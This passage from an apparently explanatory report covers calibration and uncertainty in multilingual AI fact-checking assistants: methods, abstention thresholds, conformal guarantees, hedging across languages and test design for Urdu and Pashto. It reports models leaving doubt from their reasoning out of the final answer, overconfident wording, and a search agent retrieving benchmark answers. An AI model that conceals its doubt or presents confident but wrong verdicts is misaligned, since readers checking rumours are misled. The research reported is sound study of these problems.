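LACE alone lowered ECE from 23.5% to 6.1% and raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79 in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Adding isotonic regression lowered ECE to 2.8%.

The comparison with ordinary rescaling is uneven because Zhou and colleagues rescaled the last layer with one correction for all languages but gave LACE a separate correction for each. Rescaling the last layer separately for each language might have achieved much of the same improvement in ECE. It would have been very unlikely to produce LLaMA3's rise in AUROC, so LACE does add something in that model. The case for LACE over simple rescaling is weak in Aya, because AUROC didn't change. Isotonic regression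 lowered LLaMA3's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.69, probably because it gave the same confidence to answers that LACE had ranked one above another.

The gains were also smaller when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers. On open factual questions, LACE lowered ECE outside English from 25.7% to 21.1% but raised it in English from 15.5% to 18.2%. On mathematical word problems, ECE fell from 38.4% to 19.3% outside English and again rose slightly in English. An assistant could keep using the last layer for English.

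LACE requires access to every layer, so only a model's developer or someone running an open model can use it. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 marked examples per language. With 500, the chosen layers were nearly the same (an average overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical), but with 100 the overlap fell to 0.51. They didn't report how using fewer examples affected calibration.

The system also has to identify the language. When the researchers gave 20% of the questions the wrong language label, expected calibration error rose by less than one point. Urdu in Latin letters could be harder, because the system might recognise the language correctly and still use layers chosen using text in Urdu script.

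### Preventing overconfidence during training

Some miscalibration comes from instruction-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example requests and good replies. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* compared three open models before and after tuning on data from well-resourced languages. It tested them on translated exam questions from Global-MMLU (42 languages) and MMLU-ProX (29 languages).

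In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy didn't change. The model probably learned to answer more decisively without learning anything that helped it answer Yoruba questions. The paper suggests that tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, which earlier theory links to poor calibration, but it doesn't test this.

It did test a remedy, **label smoothing**, which changes the target that the model learns to match. Normally the right label has a target probability of 1 and every other label 0. Smoothing spreads a small share $\beta$ evenly over all $K$ labels:

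$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,y_k + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. With four labels and $\beta = 0.1$, the right label's target is 0.925 and each wrong one's is 0.025, so training no longer rewards the model for approaching complete certainty. On Global-MMLU, the average ECE after tuning on two different datasets, OpenHermes and Tulu 3, was:

| Model | Before tuning | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
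|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Smoothing removed most of the harm, changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points and required no data in low-resource languages. The harm was large only in Gemma, the smallest model.

The results are less clear on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question. The paper concludes that tuning worsens calibration in all languages, but Mistral's average ECE on this benchmark fell from 15.0% to about 13% after tuning. Smoothing lowered Llama's ECE by at most 1.5 points. In one Llama comparison, accuracy also rose by nine points with smoothing. That is far larger than any other change, and the paper doesn't explain it.

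Label smoothing lowers confidence, so it suits overconfident models. It could worsen calibration in an underconfident model, as LLaMA3 was in some languages. It is also applied during training, so a newspaper in Lahore that builds an assistant on a commercial model can't use it, though the newspaper can still rescale the model's confidence.

### Why an English threshold gives a different error rate in Urdu

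An assistant with badly calibrated confidence will make more errors than planned if it uses an abstention threshold chosen for English in Urdu. But its error rates in the two languages can differ even if it is perfectly calibrated in both. Suppose it answers whenever its confidence is at least 80%, and its confidence on the claims it answers averages 97% in English and 84% in Urdu. It would then be wrong on 3% of the English claims it answers and 16% of the Urdu ones.

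*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in commercial decision models like those Du and colleagues tested. It set a confidence threshold for OpenAI's gpt-6-luna that kept errors within 5% on a sample of English questions, then applied the same threshold to new questions in every language.

On short requests such as "what's the time", where the model had to identify the user's intention, errors exceeded 5% in 12 of 51 languages. The rate was 2% in Urdu and just over 5% in Amharic. On XNLI, which resembles the step of comparing a claim with evidence, errors exceeded 5% in all 15 languages. The model accepted 45% of its English answers and got 9% of those wrong. In Urdu it accepted only 26% and got 24% of those wrong. The Urdu rate is imprecise because it comes from fewer than 40 accepted answers, but Yao and colleagues also found no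 threshold that kept Urdu errors within 5% on the tuning questions, which means the model could meet the target only by declining everything.

### Equal error rates, fewer answers

Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language can equalise the error rates, but users in some languages then get fewer answers. In an invented example, an Urdu assistant gives 40 verdicts at 90% confidence and 60 at 50%. If the error rate is limited to 12%, its English counterpart can answer all 100 claims, but the Urdu assistant can answer only the 40 high-confidence ones, because adding the other 60 would bring its error rate to 34%.

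Yao and colleagues found a similar difference. They used 1,000 of the short requests and gave each of the 51 languages its own threshold, aiming for 5% errors. The shares of requests answered were:

| Model | English | Average of the other 50 languages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 57.8% | 40.5% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 81.1% | 63.1% |
| Perplexity Decider | 86.7% | 67.8% |

Using a threshold of 0.9 in every language also led to more answers in English. gpt-6-luna was almost equally accurate in English and Urdu (78% and 76%), but it answered 59% of the English requests and 45% of the Urdu ones. The gap wasn't visible in the model's ECE, which in every language was within two points of the English figure. Many of the withheld answers were right, so 0.9 was needlessly strict for Urdu in this test. On XNLI, however, even an English threshold was far too lenient, so a threshold has to suit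 the task as well as the language.

Translating the requests into English before classifying them reduced the gap. Among requests the models classified correctly in both languages, English had been 9 to 12 points more likely to get an answer at the 0.9 threshold, and translation cut this to about one point. With error rates equalised, English still led by 7 to 14 points. The requests were originally written in English, which could have exaggerated the benefit of translation, but the benefit at 0.9 remained when Yao and colleagues looked only at the translations that differed most from the original wording. They also tested requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, and the models again answered the English translations more often, by 25 to 33 points. So the gap isn't only due to awkward translation out of English.

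The thresholds need a fair number of marked answers. A threshold that just meets the target on a small sample will often miss it on new cases, and with 83 examples per language this happened more than half the time. A stricter method accepts a threshold only if a statistical test gives 90% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5%. Even without a single observed error, that takes 45 answers above the threshold:

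$$0.95^{45} \approx 0.099 < 0.10$$

With 300 marked examples per language, the strict method found an acceptable threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model and 55% for Perplexity's, but in only 11% for gpt-6-luna.

### Guarantees for each language

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. For each of $n$ marked examples, it computes a score, one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It then takes the score $\hat{q}$ at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in ascending order, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will tolerate. For a new case $x$, it keeps every answer whose probability is high enough:

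$$C(x) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat{q}\,\}$$

With 100 marked Urdu claims and an allowed error rate of 10%, $\hat{q}$ is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the assistant keeps any verdict with a probability of at least 0.3. If it gives a claim an 80% chance of being false, it keeps only the verdict "false". At 60%, it keeps both verdicts and so abstains. The kept verdicts include the right one at least 90% of the time, provided the new claims resemble the marked ones.

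The guarantee that a model's sets of possible answers will contain the right one at a chosen rate can fail for individual languages. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) tested it on African news articles, sorted by topic, and on tweets, sorted by sentiment. With one threshold for all languages, the sets contained the right answer 90% of the time overall but only 77.5% of the time for Somali news. Separate thresholds, which needed only 100 to 200 labeled examples per language, brought every language to between 89% and 91%.

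The share of items the system had to pass to a person again varied with the task: 43% of Somali articles, fewer than 5% of Amharic articles and 85% of Amharic tweets. The classifier was a simple program that counts words and letter sequences, so a language model would probably pass on a smaller share.

The guarantee also limits wrong answers only as a share of all cases, not of the cases answered. An assistant that answers 20 of 100 Urdu claims and gets 10 of them wrong still meets a 10% limit. In Mariya's medical test, Qwen's sets contained the right answer 90% of the time in both English and Arabic, but sets with a single option were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic.

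With news, it is hard to ensure that new claims resemble those used to set the threshold. When Vangala and Navya set thresholds on one published batch of tweets and tested them on another, the figure for Moroccan Arabic dropped from 90% to 80%. Rumours change faster than the tweets did between those batches, so a threshold set before an election or a flood may not hold during it.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

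An assistant with low confidence in its verdict can also pass the claim to a stronger model instead of abstaining. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of small models, each pair from a single family. The researchers ranked all the questions by the smaller model's confidence and sent the least confident half to the larger one.

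Choosing questions by confidence rather than at random raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 on sorting texts by topic. It made almost no difference on knowledge and reasoning questions, where even the most confident fifth of answers were wrong 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. An assistant that judges claims from memory could have the same problem, keeping its confident mistakes and passing on claims it would have judged correctly.

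Ranking questions from all languages together made the share sent to the larger model differ by up to 30 percentage points between languages. On average, 52% of the Urdu questions went to the larger model, compared with 44% of the English ones, and Urdu wasn't usually at a disadvantage.

Hossen and colleagues also tried sending half the questions in each language to the stronger model. Overall accuracy hardly changed. English gained 1.4 points on average and Urdu lost 0.4, so the accuracy gap between them widened slightly. If Urdu verdicts are wrong more often, it is reasonable to send more of them to the stronger model. But if the first model is overconfident in Urdu, a shared ranking would send fewer Urdu claims even though more of them need it.

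## Does the reader get to see the assistant's doubt?

Readers usually don't see the assistant's doubt, because models often express it while reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. Readers tend to trust an answer that contains no hedge. The effect of a hedge depends on the language. The experiments behind these findings used math problems, exam questions and trivia, and none tested how people read hedges in Urdu, Pashto or Amharic.

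### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

Many assistants reason at length before they answer, but users normally read only the answer. Kang and Kim compared the reasoning with the answers in four open models on 1,250 easy math problems, 125 in each of ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Yoruba and Zulu. GPT-5.5 identified the wrong answers that came from a serious misunderstanding of the question. Another model then looked for explicit doubt about what the question meant, such as a remark that the wording was confusing.

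| Model | Misunderstood questions | Doubt in the reasoning | Doubt in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 358 | 94.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 95.5% | 10.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92 | 44.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59 | 44.1% | 0% |

The largest model misunderstood far fewer questions than the smallest, but when it did, its answer never mentioned any doubt.

In one Swahili problem, the Doubtfire sisters adopt 7 kittens, and then the family's two cats, Patchy and Trixie, have kittens too. Patchy has three times as many as the sisters adopted and Trixie has 12, so the family has 7 + 21 + 12 = 40 kittens. When gpt-oss-20b worked on the problem, its reasoning showed doubt about whether one phrase meant "bring home" or "drive home", and whether the 7 animals were kittens or adult cats. It then calculated Patchy's kittens as three times Trixie's 12 and answered 55 without any caveat. Seeing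 these doubts would have warned a reader that the model had trouble with the Swahili, but wouldn't have led them to the mistake, which was in a different phrase.

Kang and Kim looked only at questions that the models had misunderstood, so the 94% doesn't show that doubt in the reasoning is a reliable warning. The Qwen models may express the same doubts about questions they understand. Mathematical answers also leave less room for caveats than replies about rumours do.

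Asking the model whether it understood doesn't solve the problem. In one of Kang and Kim's tests, Qwen3-4B answered each question, reported whether it had understood it, and got a second attempt with an English translation if it hadn't. Its accuracy in Yoruba was 5%, compared with 78% when it always had a translation, so it must rarely have reported that it hadn't understood.

It may be better to train the model to act on its doubt by requesting a translation. Kang and Kim had the model attempt each training question four times with an English translation and four times without. They counted translation as useful if it raised the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points. Wrong answers earned no reward. Right answers earned 1, with 0.1 added if the model had requested a useful translation or subtracted if it had requested an unnecessary one. After this training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy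 on the easy problems rose from 9% to 56% in Yoruba and from 8% to 87% in Zulu, though neither language was in the training data. In Telugu it rose only from 67% to 68%, while translating every question would have brought it to 82%.

A fact-checking assistant could similarly ask the woman in Multan whether her message says the 5,000-rupee note will be withdrawn or only redesigned. She can answer that easily, whereas a general warning about uncertainty would give her nothing to act on.

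### Wording that matches the wrong confidence

Users who open the reasoning may not get a good picture of the model's confidence either. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the wording of each reasoning step with the model's internal confidence in that step. An AI judge rated how decisive the wording would sound to a person, from 0 to 1. With $D$ for this rating and $C$ for internal confidence, the score for a step $s$ is:

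$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

A step that sounds 90% sure when the model's internal confidence is 50% scores 0.6.

Across seven models, training a model to reason didn't by itself make its wording match its confidence better. Prompts that had improved that match in ordinary models mostly failed with reasoning models. A newspaper in Lahore therefore can't count on an instruction like "say when you are unsure" to work.

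An assistant's wording could mislead readers even if it perfectly matched the assistant's internal confidence. One of the models, QwQ-32B, solved 87% of a set of olympiad problems but only 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. The decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.75 to 0.55, and its internal confidence, measured by how consistently it repeated each step, fell even less, from 0.79 to 0.70. If its wording had matched its confidence exactly, its answers to the expert questions would have sounded even more certain. (Individual steps can be right even if the final answer is wrong, so accuracy is only a rough standard here.) Developers should therefore correct an assistant's confidence before the assistant bases its wording on it.

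Gani and colleagues also found that different measures of internal confidence often disagreed. On the expert questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82 by one measure and 0.61 by another. Part of that difference comes from scale, because the second measure divides a token score by a fixed number and caps the result at 1.

### "Probably" in another language

Hedging words are imprecise even within one language. In studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. "It is possible that this vaccine causes infertility" may therefore sound more likely than "it is possible that the match will be postponed", even if the assistant is equally confident in both.

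Speakers of different languages also hedge to different degrees. Japanese speakers routinely say "I think" or "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers tend to express certainty more often. A Japanese "I think" may therefore signal less doubt than its English translation.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) were among the first to study how models express certainty in multiple languages. They noted that the models had improved much more in fluency than in expressing uncertainty, and called for more work on calibration in other languages.

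In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Model answers rarely indicate certainty or doubt unless the prompt asks for it, so each prompt included ten example answers, five with phrases of certainty and five with phrases of doubt. Paid online workers had supplied the phrases for each language. Workers who reported advanced proficiency in the language then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

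GPT-4o roughly followed each language's habits. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, and in Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English. But its strong phrases were less reliable outside English. Answers with strong phrases were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. For the smallest Llama model, this error rate rose from 38% in English to 77% in German.

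The raters reached only fair or moderate agreement on how strong a phrase was, so some of the disagreement over hedges is between speakers of the same language.

Rathi and colleagues chose well-resourced languages because raters were easier to find. Urdu has its own range of hedges, from *shayad* ("perhaps") to *ghaliban* ("probably"). If an assistant drafts its verdict in English and translates the "probably" in "probably false" as *shayad*, it weakens the verdict even though its confidence hasn't changed. Developers would have to measure how much probability Urdu readers attach to each word.

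### What readers do with the wording

Rathi and colleagues then tested readers who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. The readers saw hard geography questions, half in each of their languages, and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

The readers relied on answers with no phrase of certainty or doubt even more than on strongly worded ones. An assistant that leaves its doubt out of an answer therefore gives the reader the impression that it is sure.

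For strongly worded answers, the researchers multiplied the share of readers who relied on them by GPT-4o's error rate:

| Language | Readers who relied on the answer | Answers that were wrong | Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The same bilingual people also relied more on weakly worded answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that this cancels out the benefit of the model's extra hedging in Japanese. This is plausible, but their table doesn't establish it, because it covers only strongly worded answers and leaves out how often the model gives them. The error rates also come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from geography trivia. The finding that readers give hedges less weight in Japanese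 is better supported, since it comes from comparing the same people in two languages.

### Can the reader check the answer elsewhere?

Everyone in that experiment could look up the answer, but someone who asks about a rumour in Urdu may have no good way to do so. There appears to be no published field study of how people in Pakistan, Afghanistan or Ethiopia use chatbots to check claims, so it isn't known how often they check the chatbot's answer elsewhere.

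The closest established service is the messaging tipline. A user forwards a suspicious message to a fact-checking organisation's WhatsApp account, and the fact-checkers send back an article about it. If they have already checked the claim, the reply can be immediate. A person has to check new rumours first, and some tiplines don't promise a reply. WhatsApp and the company Proto launched one before India's 2019 election. The journalism institute Poynter reported that, according to the project's website, the tipline's main purpose was to gather data for research and it couldn't respond to every user. News reports at the launch presented it as a way to curb fake news.

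Fact-checking in Pakistan is fairly new. According to the Pakistani website Digital Rights Monitor, independent fact-checkers began to emerge around the 2018 election, and the news agency AFP began publishing fact-checks about the country that July. The site also reports that much of the population lacks digital literacy. Many people may therefore find it hard to judge a source even when the assistant provides one.

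Established news outlets aren't always reliable for checking claims in the first hours after an event. *When Knowing What Is Real Saves Lives*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), describes a Pakistani man in Australia who shared a name with one of the alleged attackers in a violent incident. People online wrongly identified him as the attacker, and he went into hiding after receiving death threats. Pakistan's information minister later said that even responsible media had quickly alleged the attackers' nationality without evidence. UNDP supports iVerify Pakistan, the fact-checking platform it credits with clarifying the story, so its account is better evidence of the harm than of how well the platform worked.

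An assistant that searched the web that day could have found several respectable pages supporting the false claim, so "Check a trusted news source" would also have been poor advice. The assistant would have been more useful if it had said that the reports were only hours old and gave no evidence for the identification.

### A percentage, a phrase, a source or a refusal

Developers can compare a percentage with the assistant's accuracy and correct it for each language. A percentage also avoids the problem of translating hedges, and in larger models it was the best of the measures that Alfarano and colleagues compared. But a precise number suggests that somebody has measured the risk of error, and an uncorrected one can be badly wrong, as Kyriakou and colleagues found with Qwen3. A percentage can also be ambiguous. "False, 60%" could mean that the verdict has a 60% chance of being right or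 that 60% of the message is false.

A verbal scale is easier to read aloud and fits more naturally into a chat. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases its scale on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". The method matches the model's confidence to a phrase and puts it inside the sentence or after it. "Probably" therefore always stands for the same range of confidence. But readers differ in how they understand each phrase, and a scale in Urdu would need its own study of Urdu readers rather than a translation of the English list.

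Sources let the reader judge the evidence directly instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. A link to the central bank's denial is more useful than any percentage. But Nguyen and colleagues found that ChatGPT often gave no sources in Twi, and many of the sources it did give were probably in another language. A list of sources can also make a verdict look credible when the pages don't support it. The assistant should at least say in the user's language what each page shows, and whether several pages repeat one original report.

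Refusing to give a verdict is the safest choice when an error could put someone in danger, but it leaves the user without help in judging the rumour. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that Urdu speakers would get more refusals than English speakers. Developers also can't rely on the model to decide when to refuse, since *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that reasoning models were significantly less likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. A refusal is more useful if it gives the reason, because the user can then wait or ask someone else if the assistant found nothing about the rumour, or rephrase the message if the assistant wasn't sure what it meant.

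These options work better together. For the banknote, the assistant could reply in Urdu: "This is probably false. I found no announcement from the State Bank, but I found very few recent pages about it." The reply gives a verdict, expresses some doubt and explains why, and it is short enough to forward to the family group.

### Does constant hedging make an assistant useless?

Hedging every verdict makes an assistant much less useful. In the earlier example, an assistant gives 40 Urdu verdicts at 90% confidence and 60 at 50%, and is wrong on 4 of the first group and 30 of the second. Suppose, using invented rates, that readers accept 80% of plain verdicts and 40% of hedged ones, whether or not the verdict is right.

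| Wording | Verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plain | 80 | 27 | 34% |
| All hedged | 40 | 14 | 34% |
| Only the 50% verdicts hedged | 56 | 15 | 27% |
| The same, but readers accept 70% of hedged verdicts | 74 | 24 | 33% |

When the assistant hedges every verdict, readers accept half as many wrong verdicts, but also half as many right ones. They become more suspicious without getting better at telling which verdicts to doubt. When the assistant hedges only the doubtful verdicts, errors make up a smaller share of what readers accept, and readers accept more right verdicts than when it hedges everything.

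Most of that benefit disappears in the last row, where readers have learned to discount hedges, as Rathi and colleagues' participants did in Japanese. An assistant that hedges too often could teach its users to discount its hedges too. If Urdu readers already discount polite hedges, the assistant may need to state its doubt more bluntly in Urdu than in English, for example by writing "I could not confirm this" instead of "this is probably false".

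## How should an assistant be tested in a particular language?

The best test uses recent claims, both true and false, that people sent to fact-checkers in that language. It compares the assistant's stated confidence with verdicts from people who know the country. About 290 claims per language are enough to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy, but measuring calibration well takes closer to 1,000. Existing archives of fact-checks are a poor substitute because they contain few true claims.

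### Collecting the claims

Suppose a newsroom in Peshawar wants to know whether it can recommend an assistant to its Pashto readers. It could set up a WhatsApp tipline and test the assistant on a random sample of the messages, since journalists picking the claims themselves would probably choose ones that looked false or interesting. The assistant should get each message as the reader sent it, including the misspellings and English abbreviations that translation or editing would remove.

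The claims should be newer than the model's training data, or the model may remember the verdict. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) distinguishes this problem from a second one, which is that the assistant may find evidence published after the claim when it searches. Search engines' date filters don't reliably prevent this, because they still return later pages.

The newsroom can avoid both problems by giving each claim to the assistant on the day it arrives and saving the reply before its own fact-checkers publish anything. The newsroom usually has time to do this. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, studied 580 claims and found that fact-checkers generally needed a couple of days to debunk a new one.

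Some old rumours will come back, and the assistant may find an existing fact-check. That helps readers but doesn't show how well the assistant judges a new claim, so the newsroom should report these cases separately. It should also keep its test claims and verdicts off the web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a search agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one medical benchmark. It was right on 97.5% of the questions where it found only the answer, compared with 87.3% overall. Across the benchmarks they tested, such leaks raised scores by at most 4%, but the effect could be larger for rumours if the agent finds the fact-check itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend using private or new questions and logging every search.

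Each Pashto claim also needs an English version, written by a person who keeps its ambiguities, and the assistant should judge both on the same day. Adding claims that English-speaking readers sent in themselves would help to explain any gap:

| Comparison | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|
| Pashto claims and their English versions | The assistant reads, searches or reasons less well in Pashto |
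| English versions of Pashto claims and claims that English speakers sent in | Pashto speakers' rumours are harder to check, perhaps because less has been written about them |

### Why fact-checkers' archives mislead

Few claims in fact-checking archives are rated true, although downloading them would be much quicker. In a collection of 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, 76.3% were false or misleading, 19.4% were unclear and 4.3% were true, according to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026). Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found that 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 organisations were "true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 fact-checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%.

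People ask about true claims much more often than that. Wack and Warren also collected 47,899 requests from users of the social network X asking its assistant, Grok, whether a post was true. Of the posts that Grok labelled true or false, it labelled 51.4% true. Grok's mistakes may have skewed that share, and it could be quite different in Pashto because the researchers searched for English phrases such as "is this true". But fact-checkers' choice of claims seems to explain much of the gap. One organisation in the collection, Wisconsin Watch, answers questions from readers, and 73.7% of its verdicts were "true".

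A test with hardly any true claims can make a useless assistant look well calibrated. Consider one that replies "false, 95% sure" to everything. These would be its results on the four sets of claims that Shah used, where "false" is right only if the reference label is "refuted", and on an imagined tipline where 60% of claims are false:

| Claims | Share that are false | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
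| Shah, English | 95% (181 of 190) | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Shah, Romanian | 90% (171 of 190) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Shah, Greek | 85% (161 of 190) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Shah, German | 57% (109 of 190) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Imagined tipline | 60% | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The assistant does exactly the same thing in English and German, but it looks almost perfectly calibrated in English and very badly calibrated in German. Its AUROC of 0.5 in every row would reveal the problem.

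Archives often can't supply enough true claims to fix this. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) started from a collection in which 90% of claims were false, and it could find only 30 true ones for 2024. Taking true claims from news reports would let a model guess the verdict from the style. A tipline avoids this problem because the true and false claims come from the same people.

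If the newsroom wants equal numbers of true and false claims in the test, it can weight the results afterwards to match the mix of claims it receives. For a tipline where 60% of claims are false, each false claim would count 1.2 times and each true one 0.8 times. The newsroom should also report results for "true" and "false" verdicts separately, because they can differ as much as GPT-4.1's did in Urdu.

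### Testing what readers actually use

The newsroom should test the same app its readers use, with web search on. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that the Grok bot on X agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings for a sample of 100 posts, significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another (64.0%). Versions of Grok accessed through the developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did.

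Developer interfaces are easier to automate than apps, and sometimes testers have little choice but to use them. Full Fact used them because it couldn't tell which version of a chatbot people were getting in the apps. A newsroom that tests this way should at least repeat a few dozen claims by hand in the app.

Testers should first ask the assistant an ordinary question, such as "Is this true?" in Pashto. In a second message in the same chat, they can ask it to choose "true", "false" or "not enough evidence" and give the percentage chance that its verdict is right. Asking for these at the start could change the answer. The first reply is worth keeping because it shows whether readers would have seen the doubt expressed by the percentage.

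A fixed set of verdicts also makes the replies easier to score. In Wack and Warren's study, two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and they agreed on 84%. They agreed on 99% of the replies that both had called either true or false. Most of the difficulty was in deciding what counted as mixed.

An assistant can give different verdicts on identical requests, so the newsroom should run some of the Pashto claims twice. The difference between the two runs shows how large a gap can arise by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, comparing two samples from the same model.

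### Getting the reference verdicts right

Professional fact-checkers often disagree. Wack and Warren cite a study in which three of them rated 188 posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. Two local fact-checkers should therefore judge each claim without seeing the assistant's reply, and a third should settle disagreements.

Errors in the reference verdicts usually make a good assistant look overconfident. If the assistant's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the reference verdicts are wrong at random, its measured accuracy on true-or-false verdicts is:

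$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 2% of the reference verdicts in English and 10% of those in Pashto were wrong, an assistant that is right on 90% of claims in both languages would appear to be right on 88% in English and 82% in Pashto. Testers who recheck the verdicts should include a random sample of those the assistant agreed with, because rechecking only those it disagreed with would bias the result in its favour.

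Local rating scales can cause a larger problem. PolitiFact has a "half true" rating, which *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023) counts as true and *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counts as false. In the collection covering 51 languages, 19.4% of claims had an unclear rating like this. The assistant that always says "false, 95% sure" would have an ECE of 0.01 there if unclear claims counted as false, and 0.19 if they counted as true.

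Fact-checkers agree least about mixed ratings. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (2022) cites a comparison of two major American organisations that found little agreement on ambiguous claims. The newsroom should decide how to convert each rating before it sees the results, and keep mixed claims in a separate category. Splitting a message into single claims will remove some of the mixed ones.

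The test has to accept "not enough evidence" as a right answer for some claims, or it will reward guessing. For each claim, the fact-checkers can record whether the evidence available on the day settled it, and separately whether it turned out to be true. If the evidence didn't settle the claim, "not enough evidence" is correct. If it did, the same answer should lower coverage but not count as a false verdict. The newsroom can score definite verdicts against what turned out to be true. For claims that nobody ever settles, it can only report how often the assistant gave a definite verdict.

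### Using an AI judge

If the assistant has to choose from a fixed set of verdicts, a simple program can mark its answers. Developers who want to score free text often use a second language model as a judge, but such judges are less reliable in low-resource languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models in 25 languages. The models' judgements were not very consistent across languages, averaging about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages, and larger models weren't necessarily better.

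Researchers who use a language model as a judge often don't check it in the language they are testing. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource work and found that 23 had checked the judge against people or known answers in at least one language, in some cases only English. An earlier study it cites found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet.

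A judge can also be too strict. Kyriakou and colleagues had two native speakers per language check 50 of the answers that GPT-4.1 had marked. GPT-4.1 agreed with the speakers on 90.3% of answers overall but did worse in Japanese, where almost all its mistakes were right answers marked wrong. Suppose an assistant gives its answers with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but the judge marks one in ten of its right answers wrong. Its measured accuracy would be 72%, and it would look overconfident by eight points.

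Pashto speakers therefore need to check the judge on a large enough sample of Pashto answers. Shah compared two AI judges with one human on 60 claims and found strong correlations (0.82 and 0.88), but 15 claims per language were too few to show whether the judges were weaker in Romanian than in English.

### How many claims?

The number depends on how small a difference the newsroom wants to detect. Suppose the assistant's accuracy is $p_1 = 80\%$ in English and $p_2 = 70\%$ in Pashto, and the two sets contain different claims. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each language needs:

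$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.37}{0.01} \approx 290$$

Matched claims can reduce this number, because some claims are hard in any language and comparing each claim with its own translation removes that source of noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison when two models answer the same questions. If $D$ is the share of claims on which the assistant is right in one language but not the other, the number of pairs is:

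$$n = \frac{7.85\,\bigl[D - (p_1 - p_2)^2\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If the assistant is right only in English on 15% of claims and only in Pashto on 5%, then $D$ is 0.20 and about 150 pairs are enough. If its results in the two languages are unrelated, $D$ is 0.38 and matching does not reduce the sample size needed.

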